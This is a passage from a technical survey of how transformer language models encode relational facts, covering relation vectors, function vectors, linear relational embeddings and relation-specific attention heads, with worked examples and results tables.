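A similar guarantee holds for knowledge graph methods that score by dot product. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* shows that if no question has more than c correct objects, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to rank all the correct objects above all the wrong ones. In FB15k-237, a harder version of FB15k, the most correct objects any question has is 4,364, so 8,729 dimensions are enough. A better ordering of the entities reduces this to 1,185.

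Evidence from real text also suggests that rank isn't the main problem. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* treated the rank limit as a serious obstacle, but *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested it by fitting a table of logits directly to next-word frequencies, restricted only by the model's rank. The table fitted the sampled frequencies well, and the transformer fitted them less closely than its rank allowed.

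A model that can represent several answers can still have trouble learning them. Zucchet and colleagues find that storing an even spread over k words takes roughly k times as much capacity as storing a single answer. They also measured the error of the 1-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo-2, using the 13-billion-parameter version as a stand-in for the true probabilities. Among contexts of similar frequency, the error was larger when more continuations were plausible. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. The network could in principle represent this language perfectly, but it failed to learn it properly when the vocabulary was very large. So a language model may well do worse on one-to-many relations, but not because their answers have to share a vector.

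### Symmetric relations without a zero vector

TransE needs a zero vector for an exactly symmetric relation because an entity such as Marie Curie has the same vector as subject and as object. In a language model, the two roles use different vectors. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) points out that modern models usually have separate tables for input and output vectors. Even where a model uses one table for both, subject enrichment changes the input vector before the model uses it to answer a question.

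A small example shows that this is enough. Let the unembedding vectors of Marie, Pierre, Warsaw and Paris each point along their own axis, so that the four coordinates of the final state are the four logits. Give the subjects and relations these vectors, with the coordinates in that order:

Marie as subject: (0, 2, 2, 0)  
Pierre as subject: (2, 0, 0, 2)  
"is married to": (2, 2, 0, 0)  
"was born in": (0, 0, 2, 2)

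Adding a subject to a relation gives the following logits.

| Prompt | Marie | Pierre | Warsaw | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie is married to | 2 | **4** | 2 | 0 |
| Pierre is married to | **4** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Marie was born in | 0 | 2 | **4** | 2 |
| Pierre was born in | 2 | 0 | 2 | **4** |

All four answers are right, and the vector for marriage is far from zero. Without that vector, Pierre and Warsaw would tie as answers for Marie. The subject itself doesn't rank first, although it did in Yao and Xu's tests of TransE.

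The old proof still applies when both entities are compared in the same space at the same layer. Let m and p be the hidden states for the names Marie and Pierre at layer 20. If adding the same vector r takes m to p and p to m, r must be zero. Averaging offsets to estimate r gives the same result if the data include every couple in both directions, because the offset from Marie to Pierre is p − m and the offset from Pierre to Marie is m − p. The average is then exactly zero for any model. Using only wives as subjects would give a non-zero average, but that vector might represent the difference between women and men rather than marriage.

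### Four facts that addition cannot get right

Now suppose that Ana was born in Paris and works in London, while Ben was born in London and works in Paris. Assume that every logit is a subject part plus a relation part:

logit(answer) = f(subject, answer) + g(relation, answer)

A word's score is the sum of a subject term f and a relation term g if the final state is a subject vector plus a relation vector, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. But f and g can be any functions, so the argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

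Only the lead of Paris over London matters. Let a be Ana's contribution to that lead, f(Ana, Paris) − f(Ana, London), and let b be Ben's. Let p be the contribution of "was born in" and q that of "works in". The four facts require

Ana was born in Paris: a + p > 0  
Ana works in London: a + q < 0  
Ben was born in London: b + p < 0  
Ben works in Paris: b + q > 0

Adding the first and last lines gives a + b + p + q > 0, but adding the middle two gives a + b + p + q < 0, so the model can get at most three of the four facts right. TransE with Euclidean distance fails on the same crossed pattern, but the proof here covers any additive score.

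Rescaling doesn't help. Before the output layer, a transformer divides the final state by a measure of its size, which can differ between the four prompts. But the divisor is positive and the same for every word, so it can't change whether Paris is ahead of London. Softmax doesn't change the order of the words either. (Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a fixed vector after the division. That leaves a loophole, because the fixed part then counts for more in some prompts than in others.)

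The contradiction arises only when the two relations' answers are swapped between subjects, as when Ana was born in Paris and works in London, while Ben was born in London and works in Paris. It isn't enough for the relations to share the same answers. If Ana was born in Paris and works there, and Ben was born in London and works there, the subject part alone can determine every answer.

If no two relations share an answer, crossing is impossible and addition can be enough. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves this for a one-layer transformer with attention and no feed-forward network. The subject raises the scores of all its answers, the relation raises the scores of all its answers, and only the correct answer gets both contributions, as in the table for the Curies. For Ana, however, Paris and London would each get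 both and tie. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler construction for relations with separate answers, in which the subject vector plus the relation vector equals the answer's vector.

Chughtai and colleagues found that addition is part of how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls facts. They calculated how much each attention head adds to each logit. Some heads read mainly from the subject and raised the same attributes whatever the question was. For example, one raised the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read mainly from the relation and raised the scores of many countries, with little regard to the subject. The right answer scored highest because both kinds of head raised its score. However, the dataset was small and handwritten, and some heads combined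 the two roles, so the results don't show that addition is the whole mechanism.

### How a transformer gets around this

Any step that multiplies something from the relation by something from the subject removes the contradiction. Suppose the relation multiplies the subject's contribution by 1 for "was born in" and by −1 for "works in". If Ana's contribution is a = 1, Ben's is b = −1 and there is no relation part, the lead of Paris is 1 for Ana's birthplace, −1 for her workplace, −1 for Ben's birthplace and 1 for his workplace, which is correct for all four facts. An affine map can also do this if each relation has its own matrix, so the four facts rule out translation at the output but not affine maps.

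Attention contains such a step. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier token and adds up vectors read from those tokens, multiplied by the weights. The weights depend on the hidden state at the last position, which by then contains the relation. For two heads reading from the subject's state s, the output is

w₁(r) V₁s + w₂(r) V₂s

where V₁ and V₂ are fixed matrices and the weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the relation r. Suppose the first head reads birthplaces and the second reads workplaces. If "was born in" gives weights of 1 and 0, and "works in" gives 0 and 1, all four facts come out right. If both weights were always one half, Paris and London would tie for Ana and for Ben. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a selector of this kind, with one head per relation, can handle relations that share answers. Even the subject heads in Pythia can depend on the relation in this way,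 since Chughtai and colleagues found that it sometimes affected how strongly they attended to the subject.

Feed-forward networks can also avoid this limit, because they can apply a non-linear function to a sum. Suppose Ana is represented by 1, Ben by −1, "was born in" by 1 and "works in" by −1. The sums are 2 and 0 for Ana, and 0 and −2 for Ben. A network that outputs Paris when the sum is far from zero and London when it is close to zero gets all four facts right. Nichani and colleagues prove that a feed-forward network whose input is the sum of the subject and relation vectors can store a whole set of facts.

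The impossibility result shows that a fixed relation vector added just before the output layer can't handle the crossed facts. One added in a middle layer might, since later layers can combine it with the subject non-linearly. The subject part may also differ between relations if the prompt mentions the relation first, as in "The birthplace of Ana is".

### Three testable predictions

A single offset between subject and object hidden states at the same layer should fail on one-to-many and symmetric relations. It can't map France to both Paris and Lyon unless the two cities' states are close together. For marriages listed in both directions, the differences cancel and the average offset is zero. The model may still answer ordinary prompts about these facts correctly, which would show that the offset fails even though the model knows the facts.

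**Additive scores should fail when relations share answers in crossed patterns.** A good test would use people like Ana and Ben, and keep only the contributions that depend on the subject alone or on the relation alone. Predictions from these contributions should be right for at most three of the four facts, even if the full model gets all four. They should be much more accurate for pairs of relations such as capital and currency, which share no answers.

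**A model that learns a fact in one direction should not thereby know it in the other.** In TransE, reversing the sign of the relation vector gives the reverse relation. In a language model, going from A to B uses A's hidden state and B's unembedding vector, while going from B to A uses B's hidden state and A's unembedding vector. Training on one direction can therefore leave the other unchanged. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, although they describe their evidence as indirect. This is the least certain of the three predictions, because the architecture lets a model learn one direction without the other but doesn't prevent it from learning to connect them.

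## Relations as vectors added inside a language model

In several experiments, researchers added a vector for a relation inside a working language model, and the model gave the right answer. These experiments don't all support the same conclusion, because the vector could play at least three roles.

| Role | What the vector does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Moves the subject's hidden state to the object's hidden state | The sum lies near the object's state, even for new subjects |
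| Vote | Raises the logits of all plausible answers to the relation, while the subject separately raises the logits of its own attributes | The same words gain from the vector whatever the subject |
| Trigger | Changes what later layers compute from the subject | Different words gain for different subjects, and the vector does nothing if it arrives too late |

Adding a vector to a hidden state can make a language model name the right capital without the vector being the offset from the country to its capital. Suppose a hidden state for China gives China a logit of 9, Beijing 6 and Paris 2. A vector that adds 5 to the logit of every capital city and nothing to that of any country changes these to 9, 11 and 7, so the model answers "Beijing". Any fixed vector that a researcher adds just before the output layer changes a given word's logit by the same amount for every subject (ignoring the final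 rescaling).

### Moving a feed-forward output to another prompt

The best-known evidence for an offset comes from Merullo and colleagues. They gave models questions with one worked example and used the logit lens to track the top token at the last position from layer to layer. Their main tasks were naming a capital city, capitalising a colour word and putting a verb into the past tense. Typically the subject became the top token first, then one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network abruptly replaced it with the answer, which stayed on top. Most of the models they tried showed this pattern, up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and it looked sharper in the larger ones.

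In GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, the switch usually came from a feed-forward network. Merullo and colleagues saved the output of the network that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", then ran the model on nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the natural next word is "China" and nothing suggests capitals. On these prompts, they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. In many cases the model ranked the country's capital much higher, and sometimes first. They did the same for the other two tasks, each time with a vector from a single prompt.

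| Task | Right answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalising a word | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

It's striking that a vector from one Polish example works for other countries at all, but only one of the three tasks is about facts, and there the vector gave the right answer about one time in five. Before the intervention, the correct capital already had an average rank of about 10 in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, and the vector raised it to about 3. For China, then, Beijing already ranked above nearly every other word. This suggests that the vector mostly lifted capitals in general past the few words ranked above them. The model's answer for Armenia also fits this reading, since it gave "Vienna", which is a capital but the wrong one.

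The vector also changed the form of the answer. When asked for the capital of Poland without a worked example, GPT2-Medium tends to begin a full sentence instead of answering "Warsaw" straight away. Adding the vector in the late layers raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%.

The capitalisation vector did have one property expected of a translation, in that −r gave the inverse relation. Adding the vector capitalised a word, and subtracting it made the capital letter lowercase again.

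Merullo and colleagues also found that the mechanism matters only when the answer has to come from the model's memory. If the prompt contained the answer, the subject never became the top token. They removed 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM and asked it about coloured objects. Accuracy fell to 1% when the model had to supply a capitalised form that wasn't in the prompt, but by only 17% when it could copy the word.

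The main weakness is how little of this rests on intervention. The insertion results come from one small model, in which the researchers chose the layers by hand. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-J, capitalisation worked well but the effects on capitals and past tenses were weaker, perhaps because they hadn't found the best layers. They also never compared the sum with a hidden state for Beijing itself. (Hernandez and colleagues did test a fixed offset between subject and answer states, as a baseline for their affine maps.)

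### Does cardinality explain the failures?

The relations between a country and its capital, a word and its capitalized form, and a verb and its past tense are all roughly one-to-one. In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues therefore tested six more relations in GPT2-Medium to see whether the subject became the top-ranked token before the answer did.

| Relation | Cardinality | Model's accuracy | Subject first, then answer? |
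|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to a broader kind | Many-to-many | 30.4% | No |
| Person to nationality | Many-to-one | 73.2% | No |
| Country to official language | Many-to-many | 71.2% | No |
| Adjective to its "un-" form | One-to-one | 12.0% | Yes |
| Verb to third person | One-to-one | 22.4% | Yes |
| Noun to plural | One-to-one | 51.6% | Only sometimes |

They conclude that the model uses vector arithmetic only for one-to-one relations, much like the fixed word vectors of word2vec. The evidence is rather thin. The appendix text lists noun plurals as a positive case, but the caption of the relevant plot describes the results as mostly negative. More importantly, they didn't insert any vectors for these six relations. The missing pattern shows that the model reached its answer by a different visible route, but a language vector might still have worked.

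Cardinality is also confounded with subject matter. All three new one-to-one relations change the form of a word, while the other three require knowledge of people, countries or animals. The only factual one-to-one relation in the study is between countries and capitals.

The algebra of dot products doesn't predict trouble with many-to-one relations such as nationality either. A simpler explanation is that Balzac's hidden state already contains "French" by the time attention reads from it. Attention could then copy the nationality directly to the last position, and "Balzac" would never need to be the top token there. Merullo and colleagues speculate that their pattern arises when attention copies a subject that earlier layers haven't enriched. But this explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why Poland's state doesn't supply "Warsaw" in the same way.

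### Separate votes from subject and relation

The vote has more direct support from Chughtai and colleagues, who measured each component's contribution to the logits. They split each attention head's contribution into a part from the subject tokens and a part from the relation tokens. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, and their main model was Pythia-2.8b.

| Component | Definition | Main effect | Share of the answer's logit |
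|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Subject tokens contribute over 10 times as much as relation tokens | Raise attributes of the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | Relation tokens contribute over 10 times as much as subject tokens | Raise many possible answers to the relation | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Anything in between | Do both | 27% |
| Feed-forward networks | All those at the last position | Raise many possible answers to the relation | 30% |

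The threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge, and the shares leave out several components that lowered the answer's logit.

Subject heads often extract an unrequested attribute, such as basketball for Michael Jordan. The paper calls this misfiring. One head extracts the sports that athletes play, and when the researchers applied it to the hidden state for the Colosseum, it promoted the word "fight".

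After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia ranks France first, Belgium second and Paris third. France ranks first because it gets both kinds of contribution, one for being a country and one for its connection to the tower. Belgium gets only the first kind, and Paris only the second. The feed-forward networks help surprisingly little in choosing between countries. On this prompt, the words they raised most included the first pieces of "Niger" and "Burkina Faso".

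When Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of the relation heads, the model's loss increased by 11% to 710%, depending on the relation. Removing the direct contribution of the subject heads increased it by 17% to 250%. They also swapped the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts about different athletes. On average, this didn't make the model worse at naming the right sport, so those heads can't have been carrying much information about the athlete.

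But the subject and relation contributions aren't fully separate. One mixed head raised "Italy" for the Colosseum, and "Italy" was the top word in both the part from the subject tokens and the part from the relation tokens. Blocking attention from earlier relation tokens to the subject moved "Italy" from first to sixteenth in the relation part, so some information about the Colosseum had already moved into the hidden states for "is in the country of".

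This leakage was greater in the larger Pythia-6.9b, where relation heads often favoured the right answer. One head raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt was about Michael Jordan and "soccer" when it was about David Beckham, while attending only to the relation tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from those tokens to the subject, the head raised the scores of the same set of sports for every player. They expect larger models to have even more sophisticated circuits.

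The ten relations also can't test the main weakness of pure addition. No two of them pair the same subjects with the same kind of answer, so the data contain no crossed facts like Ana's and Ben's. The results show that votes are a large part of recall on data where votes alone could have been enough.

### Vectors that later layers act on

Evidence for a trigger comes from in-context learning, a language model's ability to continue a pattern from examples in its prompt. Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a model is likely to output "Lima" even though the word "capital" does not appear in the prompt.

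Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether a model compresses such examples into one vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They ended a list of examples with an unrelated dummy query and saved the hidden state at the final arrow, at an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the hidden state at its arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

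The saved vector can't be an offset in the sense of the table above, because it overwrites the hidden state at the arrow. Since the vector comes from a prompt about a different word, that position no longer holds anything about the new query. Later layers have to get the query from its own token and combine it with the vector. Hendel and colleagues also inserted vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples put verbs in the past tense but the vector came from a task that put them in the "-ing" form, LLaMA produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

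Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from the outputs of attention heads. They first shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the prompt no longer defined a task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, they kept the ten of 448 heads with the largest average effect across tasks. For each task, they summed these heads' average outputs to get a function vector, which they added to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the network.

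| Model | Accuracy without the vector | With the function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly given ten examples. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but adding the country–capital vector makes it name Amsterdam. Over many countries, adding the vector raised the share of continuations of this prompt that contained the capital from 7.4% to 72.4%.

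The best reason to call a function vector a trigger is that its effect depends on the layer where it is added. Function vectors work in early and middle layers but have almost no effect in late ones, and the drop is sharpest in the largest models. A vote would work just as well at the end of the network, where no further layers can interfere with it. Todd and colleagues point out that the vectors of Merullo and colleagues have their strongest effect in late layers and little or none in early ones. The two experiments have probably found different mechanisms, and success with one isn't evidence for the other.

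The words that gain most from adding the country–capital vector depend on the country in the query. With "South Africa", the biggest gains went to the first tokens of South African cities, including Pretoria, Johannesburg and Durban. With "Syria", they went to Damascus, Raqqa and Aleppo, among others. When Todd and colleagues read the vector itself through the output layer, its top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, which gained much less for either country. If the vector simply added a fixed amount to each word's score, the same words would gain most for every country, so later computation in the model must be combining the vector with the subject.

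A function vector may still work partly by favouring particular output words, though how much this helps depends on the task. Todd and colleagues constructed substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words as the originals when decoded through the output layer. The substitute reached 58.1% accuracy at naming countries' capitals, compared with 83.2% for the real function vector, but only 5.7% at capitalising words, compared with 70.5%.

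Function vectors can sometimes also be added to each other. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in a list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result should make the model give the capital of the last country. It did so 60% of the time in GPT-J, compared with 32% from ten examples in the prompt. The same method failed for translation into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% from examples. The successful cases combine choosing a word with transforming it, which may be separate steps in the model. They don't show that two factual relations compose by addition, as they do in TransE.

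### Antonyms, weekdays and merged tasks

No constant offset can turn every word into its antonym, because antonyms are symmetric and the offset would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues nevertheless found that the antonym function vector gave GPT-J 48.2% accuracy. They also tested "next item" and "previous item" tasks, which include days, months and letters. Seven steps of "next" lead from Monday back to Monday, so a constant offset would again have to be zero. Function vectors raised accuracy on both tasks in GPT-J and in every size of Llama 2. In sample outputs from GPT-J, the "next" vector took Sunday to Monday, December to January and "z" to "a".

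This is good evidence against an offset between word vectors. On its own it doesn't rule out a vote, because a vote can also handle symmetric relations, such as the one between Marie and Pierre Curie. The case against a pure vote depends on the effect being lost in late layers and on which words become more likely.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, that task vectors work poorly when a task is merged with its inverse. For example, a prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b", so the model has to switch the case of each letter. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-7B did this perfectly. With a task vector, it scored 91% on lower to upper case alone and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% on the merged task. It usually produced the right letter, but got the case right only about half the time. Task vectors also did badly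 on merged translation and grammar tasks, although the model was less accurate on these than on the case task even with examples. For translation between English and French in both directions, accuracy was 54% with examples and 35% with the vector.

Antonyms were an exception, at 73% with the vector and 83% with examples. Dong and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a task vector works like one single example, built as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example gives the model only a matrix of rank one, W = abᵀ, which sends every input to a multiple of the vector a. Suppose such a matrix sends x to y and y back to x. Both are then multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c, and

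x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

So c is 1 or −1. A pair is therefore reversible only if its vectors are identical, as in a copying task, or exact opposites, which is how they interpret antonyms.

If antonyms differ only by a change of sign, the antonym result is weaker evidence about symmetric relations in general than it first seemed. However, the theory can't be literally true of real models. A rank-one matrix would also send every country to a multiple of the same vector, so it couldn't map countries to their capitals, and it can't step through seven weekdays. The experimental result is more convincing than the explanation. One vector often fails when the right operation depends on which side of the relation the query comes from.

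### Larger models and relation-specific neurons

The basic finding about function vectors holds beyond the first six tasks. On 34 more tasks, Todd and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B, again without examples in the prompt. Dong and colleagues confirmed that one vector is enough for many factual tasks in Llama-13B, where accuracy rose from 6.9% to 68.8%. Some simple relations are exceptions, such as the sport a person plays, whose function vector had little effect in GPT-J. The division into subject votes and relation votes has held up less well, since it was already blurry in Pythia-6.9b.

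Related work looks for the relation in individual neurons, the units of a network. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) tests candidate neurons by switching them off and comparing the damage to facts with the chosen relation against the damage to facts with other relations. It finds neurons that matter for a particular relation whatever the subject, some of them in more than one language. Switching off more of a relation's neurons made the model lose more of that relation's facts.

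This supports the view that part of the computation is specific to the relation, not to any one subject. It doesn't show that the relation is a fixed vector, because a neuron's output can vary with the subject. Several relations, including ones with little in common, can also share neurons, and switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the model's answers about another.

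## Relations as affine maps from subject to answer

A relation vector added just before the output layer can't get all four facts about Ana and Ben right, but an affine map can if each relation has its own matrix. There is some reason to expect such maps, because an attention head's output is linear in the subject's state as long as its attention weights depend only on the relation. But those weights can also depend on the subject, and feed-forward networks are non-linear, so only experiments can show whether an affine map is good enough. Hernandez and colleagues, who ran the main experiments, named their map a linear relational embedding (LRE) after Paccanaro and Hinton's method, but they extract it from a trained language model and include a constant.

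### Deriving the map

A language model completes the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer, and let o be the final-layer state at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word. For a fixed wording of the relation, we can treat the model's computation from s to o as a function, o = F(s).

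Near an example subject s₀, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces F with its tangent:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each coordinate of the output changes with each coordinate of the input. The right-hand side is an affine map. It is only reliable close to s₀, so the tangent at Miles Davis won't work for other musicians unless F has roughly the same slope at all of them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore average over eight example subjects sᵢ, with answer states oᵢ and Jacobians Jᵢ:

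W = mean of Jᵢ  
b = mean of (oᵢ − Jᵢsᵢ)

The prompt for each example also contains the other seven with their answers, which makes the model more likely to give the intended kind of answer. The map for a new subject is

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The scale factor β should be 1 in theory, but Hernandez and colleagues found that for four relations, the output changed from one subject to another by an average of 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted. They attribute this to layer normalization, a step inside a transformer that rescales vectors, making their original size unavailable to later computations. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) explains that if β is too small, the constant outweighs the subject's contribution and the map gives much the same answer for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues set β once per model, at 2.25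 for GPT-J, which raised average faithfulness from 43% to 59%.

Translation is the special case in which W is the identity matrix and β is 1. The constant b is then the average offset from subject to answer, oᵢ − sᵢ, and the map is s + b. If β is 0 instead, the map reduces to b and gives every subject the same answer. This constant map still agreed with GPT-J 17% of the time on average, because some relations have few possible answers.

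An LRE also has a counterpart among the knowledge graph formulas. Ignoring the final rescaling, it gives a word with unembedding vector u the score

u · LRE(s) = β uᵀWs + u · b

The first term is a bilinear form like the one in RESCAL. The second is the part of the word's score that doesn't depend on the subject.

### How often the map agrees with the model

Hernandez and colleagues collected more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations, of which 26 were factual, eight commonsense (such as the colour of a fruit), six linguistic and seven biases (such as the gender a model associates with an occupation). They tested GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, each only on the facts it got right, which for GPT-J was about half. They estimated each map 24 times from different sets of eight examples and measured its faithfulness on other subjects.

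In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half the relations. The table shows some of the best and worst results, along with a replication by Rohweder and colleagues on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model.

| Relation | Faithfulness in GPT-J | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 98% | not tested |
| Verb to past tense | 95% | not tested |
| Country to largest city | 92% | 92% |
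| Country to capital | 88% | 88% |
| Person to sport | 76% | 95% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 80% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 54% |
| Person to mother | 14% | 7% |
| Person to father | 7% | 7% |
| Company to CEO | 6% | 5% |

The higher figures for OLMo may be partly due to the method, because Rohweder and colleagues chose β and the layer separately for each relation, using the same subjects on which they then reported faithfulness. Affine maps fail on much the same relations in both models. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies (an appendix gives an average of about 90), yet none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% on this relation at any layer. So the model has these facts but must retrieve them in some other way.

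Translation did clearly worse than the full affine map, and so did reading the subject's state directly through the output layer. Fitting a matrix by linear regression to the same eight examples was also worse. This isn't surprising, because eight pairs of vectors leave most of the almost 17 million entries in a GPT-J matrix undetermined, whereas each Jacobian supplies a complete matrix.

The map also did badly when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's input vector instead of its middle-layer state, which suggests that the map depends on subject enrichment. The subject's state doesn't have to contain the relation, though, since maps estimated from full prompts worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject.

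For "plays the sport of", the map works when s comes from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but faithfulness falls sharply when s comes from later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that these later layers discard facts about the athlete to predict the next word, which in this prompt is "plays". This fits their finding that faithfulness didn't fall when they listed athletes and sports without "plays the sport of", so that the sport came next.

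### The matrix and the constant

The failure of translation is limited evidence against relation vectors, because the state s comes from a middle layer and o from the last one, and the two layers may store information in different formats. A better test would use one matrix, shared across several relations, to convert between the formats, and add a separate constant vector for each relation.

Rohweder and colleagues did something close to this with 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B names both cities correctly. They combined the constant from one relation with the matrix from the other. They did the same for the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers matched the true answer.

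| Source of the matrix | Capital | Largest city | Position | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation as the constant | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| The other relation in the pair | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| A neutral prompt, "… is known for" | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| No matrix, constant only | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

When both relations used the largest-city matrix and differed only in their constants, the maps identified 12 capitals and 12 largest cities, as many as with separate matrices. For this pair of relations, the constant acts much like a relation vector, selecting capitals or large cities from what the shared matrix has extracted about the country.

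Sharing a matrix has limits. A matrix estimated from a prompt about currencies produced only six capitals and five largest cities. Using one matrix for two relations also makes the scores additive again, so it can't work for crossed facts such as Ana's and Ben's. Neither pair of relations contains such facts. Fathers and mothers would be a stricter test, because both answers are names of people, but the ordinary maps for those relations rarely give the right answer.

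In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tried the reverse, keeping the matrix and dropping the constant. They used a collection of word pairs built for testing analogies, with 50 pairs per relation. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness in GPT-J, compared with 95% for the full map. For the other relations, such as animals and their young, faithfulness was 40% with the matrix alone and 61% with the full map.

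Translation showed the opposite pattern, failing on word forms but doing well on some of the relations for which the matrix alone was poor. Xia and Kalita tested Llama-7B on the relation between things and their colours in several languages. The matrix alone scored 19%, adding just the constant b to the subject's state scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%. There are few common colours, so a constant that favours them may be enough to get many answers right.

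The results for word forms need some caution because a map can score well just by repeating the subject. If the model splits a noun ending in "-ness" into stem and ending, first-token scoring counts the stem as correct. When the task was to turn an adjective into such a noun, the matrix's top prediction was the full noun in 7 cases and only the stem in 35. For plurals, the top prediction was the full form in all 42 cases.

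These findings are consistent with the experiments of Merullo and colleagues, in which adding a vector worked well for capitalising words. They added it at the last position in late layers, when the subject was already present there. Xia and Kalita's translation has to get from a middle-layer state at the subject all the way to the final state.

### Attention heads that carry out a relation

An LRE describes the model's behaviour without showing which components produce it. Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for these components in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They multiplied the fixed matrix that each attention head applies to what it reads by the model's input vectors on one side and its unembedding vectors on the other. This gives a score for every pair of tokens, such as "France" and "Paris", without running the model.

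They counted a head as implementing "country to capital" if the capital was among its top 10 tokens for at least 15% of countries (the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). They did this for 20 relations in six models, then switched off the heads they had found, up to 150 at a time in most models. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks went from 89% to 90%. For official languages, accuracy fell from 100% to 8%. The drops were often smaller in Llama 3.1.

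This is good evidence that some relations exist as matrices in the model's weights. But many heads implement the same relation to different degrees, and one head often implements several. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that matched any relation matched relations from more than one category, such as knowledge and grammar, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. Between 20% and 36% of the matching heads lowered the score of the right answer for at least one relation. The matrix W in an LRE therefore probably combines many heads' matrices with the effects of other layers.

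### Running the map backwards

A map can predict a model's answers without describing how the model finds them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used the map to calculate a change to the subject's state, made that change in the running model and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

Suppose we want GPT-J to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so let s′ be his state as subject and o′ the answer state he leads to. If the LRE is right for both musicians, then

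o = βWs + b  
o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives o′ − o = βW(s′ − s), so the required change to Miles Davis's state is

Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, Hernandez and colleagues inverted only the strongest directions of W, usually about 50 to 250 of them, because a full inverse magnifies the directions in which W has the least effect, and these are mostly noise. They also left out the factor 1/β because larger changes worked better, so the edit in GPT-J is 2.25 times as large as the formula gives.

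They counted an edit as successful if the model's top answer became the target, here "guitar". The success rate, which they call causality, averaged 81% over all relations in GPT-J and reached 99% for capitals. For several relations, the edit worked about as well as replacing s with the real s′, which is the best result one could expect. Putting the answer state o′ in the subject's place didn't reproduce this pattern, so the edit does more than insert the answer into the prompt.

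Causality and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.84 across relations, so the maps that predict the model's answers well are mostly also the ones that can change them. That correlation comes from choosing the layer and the number of inverted directions that give the best causality. Choosing them for faithfulness instead lowers it to 0.74. Hernandez and colleagues also picked β = 2.25 because it made the two measures agree best, so 0.84 is a somewhat high estimate.

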